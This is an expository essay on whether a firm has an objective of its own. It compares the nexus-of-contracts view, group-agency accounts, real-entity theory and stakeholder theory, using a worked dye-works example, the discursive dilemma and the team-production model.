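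Gindis's objection is sound. It defeats the claim that all of a firm's contracts are among individuals, but it doesn't affect the claim that a firm has no objective. New Zealand law has recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017, but that status doesn't show that the river has an objective. Some theorists go further and hold that a firm is a real entity. Gindis (2009) reconsiders that position in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, and *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025) applies it to the organization as distinct from its legal vehicle, the corporation.

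### Assets that the owners' creditors cannot take

A defender of the contractual view can say that the legal person is only a convenience, because people could build something equivalent out of private agreements if the law didn't provide it. Gindis reports a version of this reply from the legal scholar Paul Mahoney, who argued that contract could create the main features of a corporation with some help from the law of trusts and agency. The idea goes back at least to 1882, when Victor Morawetz observed in a treatise on corporations that ordinary partnerships had already managed to act as a unit under a single name.

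The reply works fairly well for limited liability, the rule that a company's creditors can't pursue its shareholders for what the company owes. The dye works could write this rule into its loan agreement, and the bank would charge more interest for the added risk. Jensen and Meckling explain limited liability in much this way. But the clause would not bind the people downstream, who never signed anything and might have a legal claim for damage.

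The reply is weaker at explaining the opposite protection, which shields the company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Suppose one of the four friends owes a wine merchant $500 and can't pay. If the friends owned the vats jointly as individuals, the merchant might be able to claim part of them and halt production. Because the company owns the vats, he can take only the friend's shares, and the company's bank has first claim on the vats. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman called this separation "asset partitioning" in 2000 and argued that providing it is the essential role of the law of organizations.

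To get the same protection by contract, each shareholder would have to get everyone he ever borrowed from to agree to rank behind the company's creditors. If 1,000 shareholders had ten creditors each, that would take 10,000 agreements. A shareholder in a hurry to borrow would be tempted to leave the clause out, and the bank could hardly check. So contracts might provide this protection in a tiny partnership, but not in a company whose shares are traded every day.

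Contractarians can accept all this and still conclude that a firm has no objective. A mortgage also affects people who never agreed to it, since a later buyer of the house takes it subject to the lender's claim, yet a mortgage has no aims. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged that statutes and courts shape the contracts people can make. Asset partitioning does show that a company is more than a bundle of agreements among willing parties. It counts against the idea that the public has no say in the terms of incorporation, because the public's laws provide something the parties couldn't practically provide for themselves.

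### How the definition spread

Jensen and Meckling's paper is about debt and shares, but it also mentions social responsibility, which Gindis explains by the political events of the time. In 1970 a group backed by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader pressed General Motors to add representatives of the public to its board. By the summer of 1976, Nader was arguing before a Senate committee that the federal government, instead of the states, should charter the largest corporations. The law professor Henry Manne testified against him the same day, telling the committee that a corporation was a legal fiction and that only individuals have responsibilities. The paper came out that autumn.

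They soon joined the public dispute with *Can the Corporation Survive?* (1978), which argued that activists wrongly imagined they could make corporations pay without making people pay, above all stockholders. It also forecast that the corporate form was "likely to disappear completely" because governments were destroying the contract rights on which it depended. The forecast was wrong, but the paper was right that people bear the cost. If a court fines the dye works $60, shareholders, workers or customers will end up $60 poorer. It doesn't follow that a company can't make decisions, since a fine on a city also falls on people, and cities make decisions.

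According to Gindis, lawyers used the definition, while economists mostly just cited it. Manne ran courses that taught economics to law professors and federal judges, and scholars who applied economics to company law, including Easterbrook and Fischel, regularly called the firm a nexus of contracts. The argument could be correct even if the motive behind it was to defeat Nader, but the political setting helps explain why a sentence about the meaning of "the firm" became so influential in debates about what companies should do.

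Bratton thought that legal scholars had given the definition of a firm as a web of contracts far too much weight. He wrote that they treated it as a discovery about what exists, when it was a change of perspective and true by definition. Jensen and Meckling had themselves said that their definition had "little substantive content", and they valued it for the questions it raised, such as why different firms make different kinds of contract. If "contract" covers every voluntary relationship, including unspoken understandings, then every firm counts as a web of contracts, so describing a firm this way doesn't show whether it has aims.

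Bratton added that lawyers hadn't needed the warning. Around 1900, some of them believed that a corporation was a new being with a will of its own, but the idea had lost its following by the end of the 1920s. Since then, legal doctrine has treated the company either as a separate entity to which managers owe duties or as a group of shareholders to whom they owe duties directly, depending on the case.

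### From "no objective" to "serve the shareholders"

Even if Jensen and Meckling are right that the dye works has no objective, its manager still has to choose a process. Their thesis rules out only the advice that he should pursue the firm's own aims. The dyers, the bank, the landlord, the customers and the shareholders all have aims of their own and dealings with the works, and the idea of a web of contracts gives no reason to favour the shareholders over the others.

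If anything, the view that a firm is a web of contracts removes a common reason for favouring shareholders. Friedman said that an executive works for the owners of the business. But Bratton observes that if there is no business apart from the contracts, ownership becomes as irrelevant as the firm itself. Shareholders supply capital in return for one kind of payment, just as dyers supply labour in return for another.

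Jensen and Meckling separately say that the relationship between stockholders and managers "fits the definition of a pure agency relationship", with the stockholders as principals. Robert Rhee, the law professor who wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay *Against Corporate Contractualism*, sees this as the second step of an argument. The first step reduces the corporation to contracts, so that it can have neither an objective nor a social responsibility, and managers appear to deal directly with shareholders. The second step makes managers the shareholders' agents, with the objective of maximizing shareholders' welfare, and any failure to do so counts as an agency cost.

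Rhee objects that the second step misdescribes the law. An agent in the legal sense is under his principal's control, but shareholders in a large company don't control its managers. Jensen and Meckling could answer that they use the word as economists do, which requires only that one person delegate decisions to another. But in that sense agency implies no duty. A gang leader who hires a driver is a principal too, and the driver has no obligation to serve him well. The 1976 paper says it deals almost entirely with how principals and agents behave, not with how they should arrange their dealings.

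Rhee is right that the moral argument depends on the second step, but he goes too far in saying that the reasoning has "only one destination", shareholder primacy. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves let a company's founders choose a goal other than market value, and the idea of a web of contracts doesn't rule that out.

Rhee also compares a manager who buys a jet for his personal use with one who pays for public safety measures beyond what regulations require. Company law condemns the first and permits the second as an ethical choice within a manager's authority, but economists, Rhee says, count both as agency costs because both reduce shareholders' profit. That is true of Jensen and Meckling's model, which assumes that outside owners care about a firm only for its effect on their wealth, but their definition of agency costs refers to the principal's welfare. If the shareholders of the dye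 works want only money, a manager who chooses the clean process costs them $50. But if they would gladly give up $50 to keep the river clean, a manager who chooses the dirty process reduces their welfare.

Easterbrook and Fischel gave a better argument for getting from contracts to a duty to shareholders, by adding a premise about what people would agree to. Workers and lenders can protect themselves with fixed terms, but shareholders, as residual claimants, would invest less without a promise that managers will work for their benefit. Founders who want to raise money will therefore make that promise, and managers ought to keep it. The argument then no longer depends on whether the firm is a fiction. Someone who believed that the dye works had aims of its own could still think that its managers should honour a promise to investors. Jensen's later case for a single corporate objective, which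 he based on what purposeful management requires, doesn't depend on the firm being a fiction either.

The added premise needs factual support, and it can fail in particular cases. The dyer who spent a year learning to work unusual vats also relied on a promise, and she too may have had no fixed term to protect her. If unwritten promises to shareholders bind a manager, the contractual view needs a reason why his unwritten promise to her does not. That the firm is a legal fiction can't be the reason, because it is equally a fiction in its dealings with shareholders and with her.

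## The view that a firm is an agent with aims of its own

Jensen and Meckling deny that a firm has an objective, on the premise that only individual human beings can have one. Some philosophers reject that premise, and some economists at least reject the idea that a firm is nothing but the people and contracts in it. The philosophers argue that people can organize themselves into a group agent, whose aims come from its own procedures. They don't believe that a firm has feelings or a mind hidden behind its members' minds.

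### French's argument from decision procedures

The American philosopher Peter French gave an early version of the argument in a 1979 article, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. He asked whether a corporation can be accountable for harm, and he thought that accountability requires intentional action. He took two ideas from the philosopher Donald Davidson: that one event can have several true descriptions, and that a person is the agent of an event if she did it intentionally under at least one of them. For example, a cook who ruins dinner by salting the soup twice didn't mean to ruin it, but she is still the agent because she added the salt on purpose.

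French argued that some events in a company can correctly be described as things the company did on purpose. He said every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of who reports to whom and who decides what. The other is a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognizing a decision as the company's own.

Suppose that, under the dye works' chart, the accountant reports on any large purchase and three directors then vote. The policy is to buy equipment that saves more than it costs. The accountant reports that a new boiler would cost $30 a year and save $40 in fuel, and the directors approve it by two votes to one. One of the two votes for it because the boilermaker is her cousin, and the other because he wants to go home. Two people raised their hands, but on French's view it is also true that the dye works bought a boiler to save fuel, because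 the vote followed the chart and the purchase fits the policy, even though neither director voted for that reason.

If a company's reasons come from its policy, the directors' motives don't determine what the company intended, much as a juror's wish to get home doesn't change what the verdict was. This answers the objection that a board's vote only adds up the directors' private wishes.

But rules of recognition aren't enough to show that a group has aims of its own. The members of a chess club could agree that a coin toss counts as the club's decision about where to meet. "The club decided to meet in the library" would then be true, yet the club would have no reason for meeting there and might decide the opposite next week. The boiler case is more convincing because the policy explains this purchase and would explain many others. Critics of French also objected that the official structure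 often fails to show how people in a company really make decisions. He could reply that the relevant structure is whatever procedure they actually follow. That seems right, though nobody could then discover a company's aims just by reading its rulebook.

### What an agent needs

Two philosophers, List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), start from agents in general and then ask whether a group can be one. *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

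1. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, about how things are.
2. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, about how things should be.
3. It can process these states and "act on their basis".

The conditions concern what the states do, not what they consist of. A cleaning robot meets them in a modest way if it maps the dirty tiles on a floor, has the goal of clean tiles and drives to the dirty ones. So a firm could meet them too without being conscious.

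At the dye works, the accounts and the reports that the board has accepted could serve as representations, and the policies it has adopted could serve as motivations, but neither is enough by itself. If the board accepts a report that a vat is cracked and then orders the dyers to fill the vat, the report doesn't influence what the works does, and it would be odd to say the works believes it. The third condition also requires reasonably consistent judgments, because a company that holds both that the vat is cracked and that it is sound can't act on its view of the vat. A group can fail this requirement even if each of its members is perfectly consistent.

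### Three directors and a plant

Ana, Ben and Cora are the only directors of a company that may build a plant. They agree to build it if and only if it would be both safe and profitable. Ana thinks it would be both. Ben thinks it would be safe but would lose money. Cora thinks it would make money but wouldn't be safe.

| Director | Safe? | Profitable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
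| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them has made a mistake in logic. But if the company adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the plant is safe and profitable, that it should build any plant that is both, and that it shouldn't build this one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The directors can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on whether to build. They will then reject the plant, but the company will have no reason to give the builder who asks why, since one majority thinks the plant is safe and another thinks it is profitable. They can instead vote only on the premises, safety and profitability, and let the conclusion follow. The company then accepts both premises and is committed to building, although Ben and Cora think it shouldn't build.

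Boards can have reason to use the second procedure because they often settle the premises at different times. Suppose that in January the company tells its insurer the plant will be safe, and in March it tells the bank the plant will be profitable. A majority of directors supports each statement. If the directors follow the majority on whether to build in June, they must go back on one of these statements or on the policy they all agreed to. A company that wants insurers and banks to rely on its word therefore sometimes has to do something most of its directors would vote against if they considered that decision alone.

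The same problem arises under other voting rules. Suppose the company must answer yes or no to each question by counting the directors' answers to that question alone, using the same rule each time. Suppose also that the rule treats yes and no alike, so that reversing every director's answer would reverse the company's. The directors split two to one on all three questions, so either the larger side wins every time or the smaller side does. If the larger side wins, the company holds that the plant is safe and profitable but that it shouldn't build. If the smaller side wins, it holds that the plant is unsafe and unprofitable but that it should build. Both results break the directors' agreement. A rule that favours one answer can avoid this. If the company said yes only when all three directors did, it would consistently answer no to all three questions, but Cora alone could then commit it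 to the view that the plant is unsafe. List and Pettit proved more generally that, when questions are connected as these are, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views, give members equal weight, decide each question separately by a single rule that treats yes and no alike, and always produce complete and consistent judgments.

### What the dilemma proves

The example shows that a company's judgment about a question need not be a simple function of its members' judgments about that question. If Cora were replaced by Dan, who agrees with Ben about everything, one director would still favour building and two would oppose it. But the vote on profitability would now fail by two to one, so the company that votes on premises would reach the opposite conclusion and not build.

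A company can even be committed to a decision that all its directors oppose. Suppose its three directors had agreed that a plant must be safe, profitable and popular in the town, and each doubted a different one of the three, so all of them opposed building it. If they voted on the conditions separately, every condition would pass by two to one, and the company would be committed to building the plant.

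None of this requires anything beyond individuals and their arrangements. The company's conclusion follows from all the directors' opinions about safety and profit, together with the procedure they use. List accordingly says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, even though social scientists often need to ascribe beliefs and desires to groups. To predict whether the company would build, someone would have to know the procedure as well as the directors' opinions.

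The dilemma does not show that the company is an agent. Three friends who will rent a holiday cottage only if it is both cheap and near the sea can split in the same way without being a group agent. To be one, the company must also keep its judgments consistent over time and act on them. The dilemma also does not show that the company has ultimate goals, meaning things it wants for their own sake. Ana, Ben and Cora supplied the rule about safe and profitable plants, perhaps only because they wanted to earn money for the shareholders, and the vote applied that rule.

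The dilemma also leaves open whether a company has interests that matter morally, so that closing it down could be bad for the company itself and not only for the people who depend on it. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents, which roughly means that others can reason with them and hold them to their word. Even if this argument shows that a company has duties, it doesn't show that anyone owes the company care. If a court rightly blamed a company for a flood, the shareholders could still dissolve it a year later, after paying everyone it owed, without wronging it.

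In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) denies that corporations even bear responsibility. He argues that some groups may be moral agents but that it makes little sense to count corporations among them, and he concludes that the state should not criminally prosecute corporations. A company could still have aims in the sense that a cleaning robot does, because something can have such aims without being a proper target of prosecution.

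### The firm as a real entity

Economists who call a firm a web of contracts could object that all this assumes there is an entity that holds the judgments. According to the real-entity theory, such an entity exists. The theory's early defenders, such as the German jurist Otto von Gierke and his English translator F. W. Maitland, thought of a corporation as a living organism with a will. According to Gindis, later defenders dropped both of these ideas. In 1911 Arthur Machen separated two claims that his predecessors had treated as one, that a corporation is an entity distinct from the sum of its members and that this entity is a person. He accepted only the first as literally true.

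Gindis defends this more modest position. He proposes that something is a real entity if people can identify it and tell it apart from other things, and if it has unity, persists through change, and has causal power. A heap of sand fails these tests because its grains are related only by position, and wind can scatter them. *Some Building Blocks for a Theory of the Firm* (Gindis 2007) lists several kinds of "glue" that hold a firm together, including its rules and routines, its division of roles, its members' attachment to a common goal, their shared beliefs, and the fit between their skills and the equipment.

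Persistence is the test that causes most trouble for the view that a firm is only its members. Alchian, who described management as continuous renegotiation, wrote that it is "not silly" to regard each new stockholder's entry as creating a new firm. If so, a company whose shares change hands every minute is a new firm every minute. Now suppose that over forty years every owner, director and dyer at the dye works leaves and someone else takes each place. The new dyers learned to mix the red from the old ones, so the works still makes the same red, and customers still come for it. The argument is then:

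1. The dye works of today is the same firm as the dye works of forty years ago.
2. Nobody who belongs to it today belonged to it then.
3. So the firm is not identical with the people who belong to it at any one time.

The argument is valid, and its first premise matches how customers, courts and accountants treat firms. But the conclusion is weaker than it may seem. A queue at a bakery can last all morning while the people in it come and go, yet few people would call the queue a basic entity. A contractarian could say that the works is likewise a series of overlapping relationships.

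Gindis therefore relies on causal power as well. He argues that a firm changes the people in it, since a dyer acquires skills and habits at the works that she wouldn't have acquired elsewhere. He also argues that firms as wholes have reputations, compete and make losses. He grants that the causal power of such wholes is controversial. A sceptic will say that the other dyers taught her. Gindis can reply that what they taught her depended on how the works had organized them, and that this organization existed before any of them arrived.

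If the real-entity theory is correct, a firm is something that could have an objective, but it takes French's argument or List and Pettit's to show that it has one. A coral reef has unity, outlives every polyp in it and shapes the lives of the next ones, but it has no aims. Gindis takes much of his theory from the lawyer Ernst Freund, who in 1897 identified the marks of a corporate body as unity, distinctiveness and "identity in succession". Gindis reads Freund as saying that a corporation is made up of agents and other things but is not literally an agent itself.

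### Objections and replies

One objection is that people designed the firm's procedures for their own purposes. The four friends wrote the rules of the dye works because they wanted an income, so the works' supposed aims look like the friends' own aims, pursued through those rules.

A defender can reply that an aim can belong to someone even if it came from others. Parents may raise a daughter to take over the family bakery, and if she comes to want the bakery, the wish is hers. Wallace (2024), in *The Reality of Shareholder Ownership*, argues that shareholders own for-profit corporations and that this makes the corporations slaves, like those in Rome. If the comparison holds, a firm can be owned and still have aims, because a Roman slave had his own wishes even though the law assigned the benefit of his work to someone else. However, the slave's wishes existed apart from anything his master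 had arranged, whereas a firm has no wishes apart from its procedures and the people who follow them. So the comparison shows that a firm's aims could be its own, but not whether they go beyond its designers' purposes.

A firm's aims can at least outlast those purposes. Suppose the friends liked the local indigo growers and made it a policy to buy from them. The friends and the growers they knew are now dead, and no one at the works cares where the indigo comes from. The buyer still follows the policy because it is her job, the accountant budgets for it, and when one local grower fails, the buyer looks for another. This is hardly an aim of any present member. That the board can revise it and the dead founders can't is a reason not to call it theirs either.

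A related puzzle is how a group agent begins. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, attributes to Pettit the view that a set of individuals becomes a corporate person by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend finds it hard to see how the set could do this unless it were already an agent. The puzzle seems manageable for companies. Each of the four friends can sign the founding rules as an individual, intending to follow them if the others do, so the works doesn't have to decide anything until the rules are in force.

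The objection that firms pursue inconsistent goals is harder to answer. The sales staff at the dye works promise every customer delivery within a week, while the manager saves money by keeping so little dye in stock that delivery takes more than a month. Gindis admits that his account sets aside internal conflict, and adds that firms are generally united enough not to break up. But a family can stay together without agreeing on any goal, so this kind of unity isn't enough to give a firm an objective.

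People are inconsistent too. A man may want both to save money and to spend it freely, but he is still an agent, and he can sometimes notice the conflict and settle it. By the same standard, the dye works has an aim about delivery if customers' complaints lead the board to decide between speed and low stocks, and the staff then follow the decision. If the two departments contradict each other for years, the firm has no single aim about delivery, though it may still have one about wages. Agency in this sense comes in degrees and can cover some subjects and not others.

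Procedures for removing inconsistency also have faults. If the company considering the plant votes on each premise, Ben can block construction by pretending to think the plant unsafe. The vote on safety then fails by two to one, and the company's official view is that the plant is unsafe, which only Cora believes. A board can guard against the opposite error, building a plant nobody wants, by taking a trial vote on every question and discussing which judgment to give up if the results conflict. This is closer to how a sensible person reasons, but it works only to the extent that the directors are honest with one another. Voting on preferences can also produce a cycle, in which each plan loses to another, and this problem becomes serious when many shareholders have to choose among several plans.

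Finally, a critic may accept that describing firms as having aims is useful but deny that the description is true. A rival may predict the dye works' prices very well by assuming that the firm wants to win the spring orders. But we can also predict where water will flow by assuming that it "seeks" the lowest point, even though water has no aims.

A firm differs from water running downhill in how it responds to obstacles. Water in a hollow stays there, even if there is lower ground beyond the rim. If a supplier stops selling a firm its red dye, the firm looks for another supplier, tries a different recipe or offers its customers brown instead. A report that customers prefer green can also change what it does. Through its officers, it can state its intentions, and others can then hold it to them. Some philosophers think that behaving this flexibly is all it takes to have an aim, for people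 as well as firms. Others think that an aim requires consciousness, in which case no firm has one. Observing firms can't settle which account is right, but it can show whether a given firm has an aim in the first sense, which is enough for most of the ways that managers, customers and courts use the word.

### Serving the firm itself

If the works has aims, it may seem to follow that its managers should serve the works. Some economists and lawyers have reached a similar conclusion for other reasons. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* describes Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout (1999) as arguing that managers should run a corporation for the benefit of the corporate entity, because this is in its long-term financial interest. It describes Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2000) as also favouring the entity over its shareholders.

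Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what benefits the firm itself. Survival is only one candidate. A company that kept all its cash and never paid a dividend would probably last longer, but a company set up to build a single bridge doesn't benefit from surviving once the bridge is open. "The company's benefit" may also be shorthand for the combined benefit of the people involved in it over many years. Company law uses the phrase "the interests of the company", but its meaning there depends on statutes and courts, not on whether the company is an agent. Gindis keeps the question of what a firm is separate from the question of how managers should run it. He is right to, because a gang may well be a group agent too, and an agent's aims don't oblige anyone to help achieve them.

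### What the dye works wants

On the group-agency view, which of the two processes the dye works wants depends on what its own valid procedure has settled, so nobody can tell from the profits and the damage alone. If the board has properly adopted a policy of using the most profitable lawful process, the works wants the dirty one, which earns $150, even if the manager would personally prefer to spare the river. If the board has resolved to keep waste out of the river, the works wants the clean one and accepts the lower profit of $100.

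The directors may also have settled the matter without noticing. Suppose a board of three has agreed to use the clean process if the damage exceeds the $50 of lost profit and the company should count damage to outsiders as its own cost. One director accepts both claims. Another accepts that the damage is $60 but thinks it is the government's business. The third thinks the company should count the damage but believes it is only $20. If the board votes on each claim separately, both pass, and the works is committed to the clean process although two of its three directors favour the dirty one.

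Often the procedure will have settled nothing. The board may have told the manager to earn a good profit and to be a good neighbour, without saying which matters more when they conflict. Or the question of the river may never have come up. In either case the works has no aim that covers the choice, so the manager can't settle it by asking what the works really wants. If the rules let him decide, his decision will become the company's, but until he makes it there is no company decision to guide him. He can refer the question to the board, but its members will be in the same position. He and they will need some reason other than the company's existing aims for preferring one process to the other.

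## The view that a firm should serve all its stakeholders

A manager whose company has no policy on the river could choose a process by asking how each one would affect everyone concerned. Stakeholder theory makes this the general rule for running a firm.

The modern use of the word "stakeholder" dates from a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, which applied it to the groups an organization could not survive without. R. Edward Freeman, an American philosopher who works on business strategy, built a theory around the term in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). He widened it to cover any group or individual that can affect what an organization achieves or is affected by it. He advised managers to list these groups, find out what each wants and plan how to deal with each.

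The dye works' list would include its dyers, customers, growers, bank, landlord and shareholders, and the people downstream. Freeman's wide definition would also include a rival works and potential thieves, since they can affect the works too. A sensible manager takes thieves into account but owes them nothing as stakeholders. The management scholar Robert Phillips therefore separated the groups a firm has moral obligations to from those that matter only because they can help or harm it.

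### Three claims under one name

By the 1990s, writers were using "stakeholder theory" for quite different claims. In *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, Donaldson and Preston (1995) distinguished three of them and pointed out that each needs a different kind of evidence or argument.

The descriptive claim is that managers do attend to stakeholders. Supporting it requires observing their decisions, and opinion surveys are a poor substitute. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) cites a survey in which 97 percent of Japanese chief executives and 84 percent of German ones said that a company should serve all its stakeholders, while 76 percent of American and 70 percent of British ones put shareholders first. The survey shows that executives differ widely in what they think companies are for, but a Japanese executive who gave the first answer may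 still close a plant as readily as an American one.

The instrumental claim is that treating stakeholders well raises a firm's profits. Testing it requires comparing firms that treat their stakeholders well with similar firms that don't. A simple correlation with profit isn't enough, because profitable firms can better afford to be generous. Someone who believes in shareholder value can accept this claim entirely. He will recommend good wages if they raise profits and stop when they no longer do.

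The normative claim is that firms, or their managers, owe it to stakeholders to consider their interests whether or not doing so is profitable. This claim needs a moral argument, so profit figures can neither establish nor refute it. Donaldson and Preston thought the other two claims rested on this one, and they based part of their argument for it on the theory of property. Owners have never had the right to use their property however they like, and the considerations that justify ownership, such as effort and need, can also support the claims of people who own no shares. This is a fair reply to the claim that managers may ignore the people downstream because the shareholders own the company. But it shows only that there are limits on what managers may do for shareholders, and a manager could respect those limits without weighing everyone's interests equally.

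### An investment that only one firm can use

Economists have a different argument for considering stakeholders, which doesn't depend on any view about what firms owe. It starts from firm-specific investment, meaning money, time or effort that is worth little outside one firm. The dyer who spent a year learning to work unusual vats made such an investment, and suppliers make them too.

Suppose the works has a recipe for a deep red that needs a variety of madder no other dyer can use. A grower would have to spend $60 a year on planting it and $20 on harvesting it. The crop is worth $120 to the works, so growing it produces a gain of $40. The manager promises the grower $100 for the crop, which would leave each side $20 better off.

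Once she has planted, she cannot recover the $60, and she has nobody else to sell to. If the manager now offers $30, she is better off accepting, because $30 covers the harvest. Even if they bargain as equals at that stage, they will split evenly the $100 that the crop is worth beyond its harvesting cost. She will then get a price of $70, which is less than she spends on planting and harvesting.

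| What happens | Grower | Works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plants and he pays the promised $100 | +$20 | +$20 | +$40 |
| She plants and they bargain again, at $70 | −$10 | +$50 | +$40 |
| She plants and he pays $30 | −$50 | +$90 | +$40 |
| She doesn't plant | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A grower who foresees this won't plant, and both sides miss a gain they could have shared. A written contract would solve the problem if it could cover everything that mattered. But if the red comes out dull, the manager can blame her plants and she can blame his dyers, and a court may not be able to tell who is right.

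A duty to shareholders alone makes the manager's promise to the grower harder to believe, since cutting the price to $30 gains the shareholders $70. His reputation gives her some protection. If she would never plant for him again, cheating costs the shareholders $20 in every later year, so keeping his word is better for them if he expects to need at least four more crops. If he expects to need three or fewer, cheating is better for them, and a grower who knows this will not plant for him.

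Easterbrook and Fischel knew that workers and suppliers make investments of this kind, but thought contracts could protect them adequately. So the dispute is partly about how often contracts fail, which one would have to settle industry by industry.

### The board as a neutral arbiter

Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, consider a harder case, in which several people make firm-specific investments in the same project and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the result. They imagine two researchers, A and B, trying to develop a drug. Each must put in time and skill that will be wasted if the venture fails.

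If two members of a team agree in advance to split the profit equally, each has a reason to shirk. Suppose one of them, A, could add $10 to the profit with an effort that costs her $6. She would receive only $5 of it, so she wouldn't make the effort. Holmström proved more generally that when nobody can observe individual effort, no contract that divides the whole output among the members of a team will stop all of them from shirking.

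If A and B put off dividing the profit, they may waste it in haggling. If they put A in charge, B will fear that she will pay him only enough to keep him from leaving. A may also find it easier to profit from B's work by threatening to sell the venture to someone else than by doing her own share.

Blair and Stout borrow their solution from a model by Rajan and Zingales, in which A and B hand control to an outsider who has invested nothing in the project and receives only a small part of its earnings. Blair and Stout argue that people do much the same when they form a public corporation. The company owns the assets, and a board decides who does what and who gets what. They call the board a "mediating hierarch" and describe directors as trustees for the corporation itself. The directors' job is to keep everyone satisfied enough that the team stays together. Blair and Stout define the good of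 the corporation as the joint welfare of the team, which includes shareholders, managers and workers, and perhaps creditors and the local community.

Such a board could help the grower. Any price between $80 and $120 leaves both her and the works at least as well off as if she had never planted. Directors who aimed at the joint gain would have no reason to renegotiate a price of $100 after she had planted, so she could rely on it.

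Blair and Stout think that no group, whether shareholders, workers or suppliers, should directly control the board, because whichever group did could exploit the others. They also regard their theory as a version of the nexus-of-contracts view, since people join the team voluntarily and for their own benefit.

Only shareholders elect the directors, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Blair and Stout reply that these votes give scattered shareholders little control, because the existing board usually chooses the candidates. They see the vote as a small check on top managers' influence. But if top managers have so much influence, a board that is neutral between workers and shareholders might still favour managers over both. Blair and Stout grant that their arrangement may raise agency costs, and they consider it the second-best solution to a problem with no perfect one. They also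 limit it mainly to companies with widely dispersed shares. If the four friends still held most of the dye works' shares, they would control its board.

In *Team Production Revisited*, Bratton (2021) judges the theory favourably, particularly as an economic explanation of the existing structure of company law. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, proposes to investigate empirically whether the arrangement is desirable. The theory gives directors a good reason to want the freedom to keep promises to people like the grower, but only their conduct could show that they use their freedom in this way.

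### A stakeholder company with a formula

Blair and Stout describe who should decide but don't provide a formula for the decision. Magill and colleagues provide one, which they introduce with the example of a small desert town with a single seller of fresh food.

The seller has already paid for each day's supply, but on some days the heat ruins it. Suppose that on a normal day the residents pay $60 for food that is worth $100 to them. Better refrigeration would raise the proportion of normal days from 70 to 80 percent for $5 a day, and raising it to 90 percent would cost another $8 a day. Each step adds an average of $6 a day to the seller's revenue, so he pays for the first and not the second. But each step also adds an average of $10 a day to the value of the food that reaches the town, so the town loses $2 a day, after costs, without the second.

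More generally, let *h* be the chance that the food survives, *K*(*h*) the cost of achieving that chance, *R* the seller's revenue on a normal day and *V* the value of the food to the residents. The seller improves his equipment until

*K*′(*h*) = *R*,

where *K*′(*h*) is the marginal cost of a higher chance. The total benefit is greatest where

*K*′(*h*) = *V*.

Buyers pay the same price for every unit, although they value the first units more than the last, so *V* is greater than *R*. Since the marginal cost rises with *h*, the seller stops too soon.

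This loss differs from the damage to the river because it falls on the firm's own customers. In the full model it can fall on workers as well, because a large firm's failures can lower wages as well as raise prices. A government could subsidize refrigerators, but Magill and colleagues doubt that a regulator could tell which spending inside a firm really reduces its risks. They suggest changing what the firm maximizes, to

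profit + consumer surplus + worker surplus.

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Worker surplus is the difference between workers' wages and the least they would have accepted for the work. In a model with one firm and identical people in each group, a firm that maximizes the sum of these surpluses and its shareholders' gains invests the right amount. It also has no reason to use its monopoly power, because raising the price would transfer money from customers to shareholders, and the lost sales would reduce the total.

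Magill and colleagues knew that economists distrust such proposals. The French economist Jean Tirole had objected that a manager can justify almost any action by its effect on some stakeholder. They answer that a usable stakeholder objective has to meet four conditions:

1. One can identify definite groups, close to the firm, that its decisions affect.
2. One can say what benefit each group receives.
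3. The benefits have relative weights, so that they add up to a single total.
4. Managers have an incentive to maximize that total.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to meet because consumer and worker surplus have no market price. Magill and colleagues propose to create such a market by having the firm issue consumer and employee rights that trade like shares. The price of a right would reflect what its holder gains from dealing with the firm. In the desert town, the second improvement would add $6 a day to the seller's revenue and $4 a day to the benefit that consumer rights represent. A manager who had to maximize the combined value of shares and rights would spend the $8.

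This works well if the people in each group are alike. But suppose three customers gain $20, $15 and $5 from dealing with the firm. If each is to hold a right, its price can't be more than the $5 gained by the customer who gains least, so the three rights will be worth $15 altogether, although the customers gain $40. A manager guided by this price will still invest too little if customers differ widely in what they gain.

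Competition causes the opposite error. When one firm's production fails, its rivals' stakeholders benefit. A firm that counts only its own stakeholders ignores this benefit and so spends too much on avoiding failure. Magill and colleagues show that giving consumers and workers less weight than shareholders improves the result. The right weights therefore depend on the state of the industry, and equal weights are correct only in special cases.

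### Jensen's objection

Jensen argued in 2001 that stakeholder theory fails as a guide for managers because it gives them several things to maximize at once and no way to choose among them. His objection has a logical part and a practical part, and the replies to them differ.

The logical part of the argument, that nobody can maximize in more than one dimension, applies only to instructions that don't say how to trade one goal against another. In the earlier choice between a plan that yields $150 with eight jobs and one that yields $100 with ten, the board can specify the trade-off in at least three ways. It can fix a weight for each job, as Magill and colleagues do for each group's surplus. It can set a constraint, such as "earn as much as possible while keeping at least nine jobs", which selects the second plan. Or it can rank the goals, so that employment matters only when plans are equally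 profitable, which selects the first.

These methods have their own defects. There may be no plan that satisfies every constraint, and a manager who strictly ranks profit above jobs would have to cut any number of jobs to earn one more dollar. But each method can give the manager a definite answer.

The practical part concerns who chooses the weights and who checks that managers apply them. In the example, the choice depends on whether a job is worth more or less than $25. If nobody fixed that figure beforehand, a manager can pick a value that favours the plan he wants for private reasons. Jensen feared that managers would use this freedom to spend the firm's money on favourite causes such as art or medical research, and that managers accountable to many groups would in effect be accountable to nobody.

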